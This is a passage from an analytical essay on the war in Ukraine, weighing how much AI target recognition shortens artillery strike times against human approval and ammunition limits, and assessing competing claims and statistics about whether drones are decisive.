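| Fire, and wait for the shell to land | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 25 min | 20.5 min | 16.5 min |

In this illustration, software that recognises the gun ten times faster saves less than a fifth of the total time, and the gun has still moved before the shell lands. Halving the time for approval and for finding ammunition would let the battery destroy the gun without AI. Software can also find more targets than the batteries can hit. If it finds 60 an hour but the batteries have shells for only six, the other 54 are not struck.

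A claimed time for Asgard or the Web therefore means little unless the army says when timing started and stopped. In a demonstration, it might stop when the software recommends a weapon, before anyone has checked for civilians or loaded a gun. If nobody jams the network and ammunition never runs short, times from an exercise will also make the system look faster than it would be in combat.

Once recognition becomes fast, commanders will feel most pressure to shorten the approval step. Some approvals are needless delays, such as passing a request through three headquarters that all say yes. Others exist because the software may have mistaken an ambulance for a military truck. Removing one of these checks could save the same five minutes as buying a better radio, and would look the same in a table, but it would also make it more likely that such a mistake goes unnoticed.

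First-person-view drones avoid much of this problem more simply. The pilot can find and hit a target with the same machine, without checking whether a distant artillery battery has shells. This may explain more of the drones' success than AI does.

### Whether drones are decisive

Several figures support the case for drones. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, attributes about 95 per cent of battlefield strikes to drones and wants an "Army of Robots". The Reset's *Drone Wars*, on the website of the British politician Tom Tugendhat, attributes 90 per cent of battlefield casualties to artillery in summer 2023 and 70 to 80 per cent to drones eighteen months later. RUSI's *Europe and Ukraine* quotes Jack Watling's estimate that drones accounted for two-thirds of the Russian tanks, vehicles and other hardware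 destroyed in a single year.

These numbers measure different things (strikes, casualties and equipment), so they don't show a steady rise from two-thirds to 95 per cent. But together they make it very hard to argue that drones play only a minor part in the war. The best case for calling them decisive also rests on Ukraine having used them to hold off a larger army while short of infantry and shells. Defense One's article goes further, arguing that robots and AI have turned several long-term trends in Ukraine's favour and that the country can now talk about winning.

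Drones' share of casualties can mislead, though, because it also rises when artillery causes fewer. If artillery caused 900 casualties a month and drones caused 100, the drones' share would be 10 per cent. If a shell shortage then cut artillery's figure to 100, the drones' share would rise to 50 per cent even though they caused no more casualties than before. In Ukraine the number of drones also rose enormously, so shortage explains only part of the change. The University of Glasgow's *Is Ukraine the future of war?* describes drones as a response to scarcity, in which a £200 consumer drone carrying a grenade could temporarily replace missing artillery shells. An army that can afford plenty of shells and aircraft might sensibly choose a different mix of weapons.

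RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* accepts that drones have been critical to Ukraine's defence, but argues that depending on them too heavily is causing Ukrainian forces significant problems. RUSI's Justin Bronk told Forces News that drones are "not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems". One tactical reason to agree with Bronk is that Russia has spent years learning to stop Ukrainian drones, so a Western army that relied mainly on drones would be using the form of attack Russia has had the most practice stopping.

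Both sides are partly right, and they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Drones have clearly become essential to fighting on land. But the figures do not show that drones can win a war without artillery, aircraft and infantry, and the Kursk offensive, Ukraine's most dramatic advance since 2022, used all of these together. Even that advance was not decisive. Eleven days after it began, Bailey, Harward and colleagues (2024) judged that neither army could win the war with a single operation.

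There is also a limit to what anyone can learn from a war that is still going on. Kursk is enough to counter the claim that surprise is no longer possible, but one case cannot show how often surprise will work, or whether the same methods would suit a country with a different army. In Forces News' *Drone wars are here*, Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations warns against treating Ukraine as a preview of the next war. Bury was similarly cautious about Kursk, writing that its eventual outcome, "rather than events a week in", would determine its wider importance.
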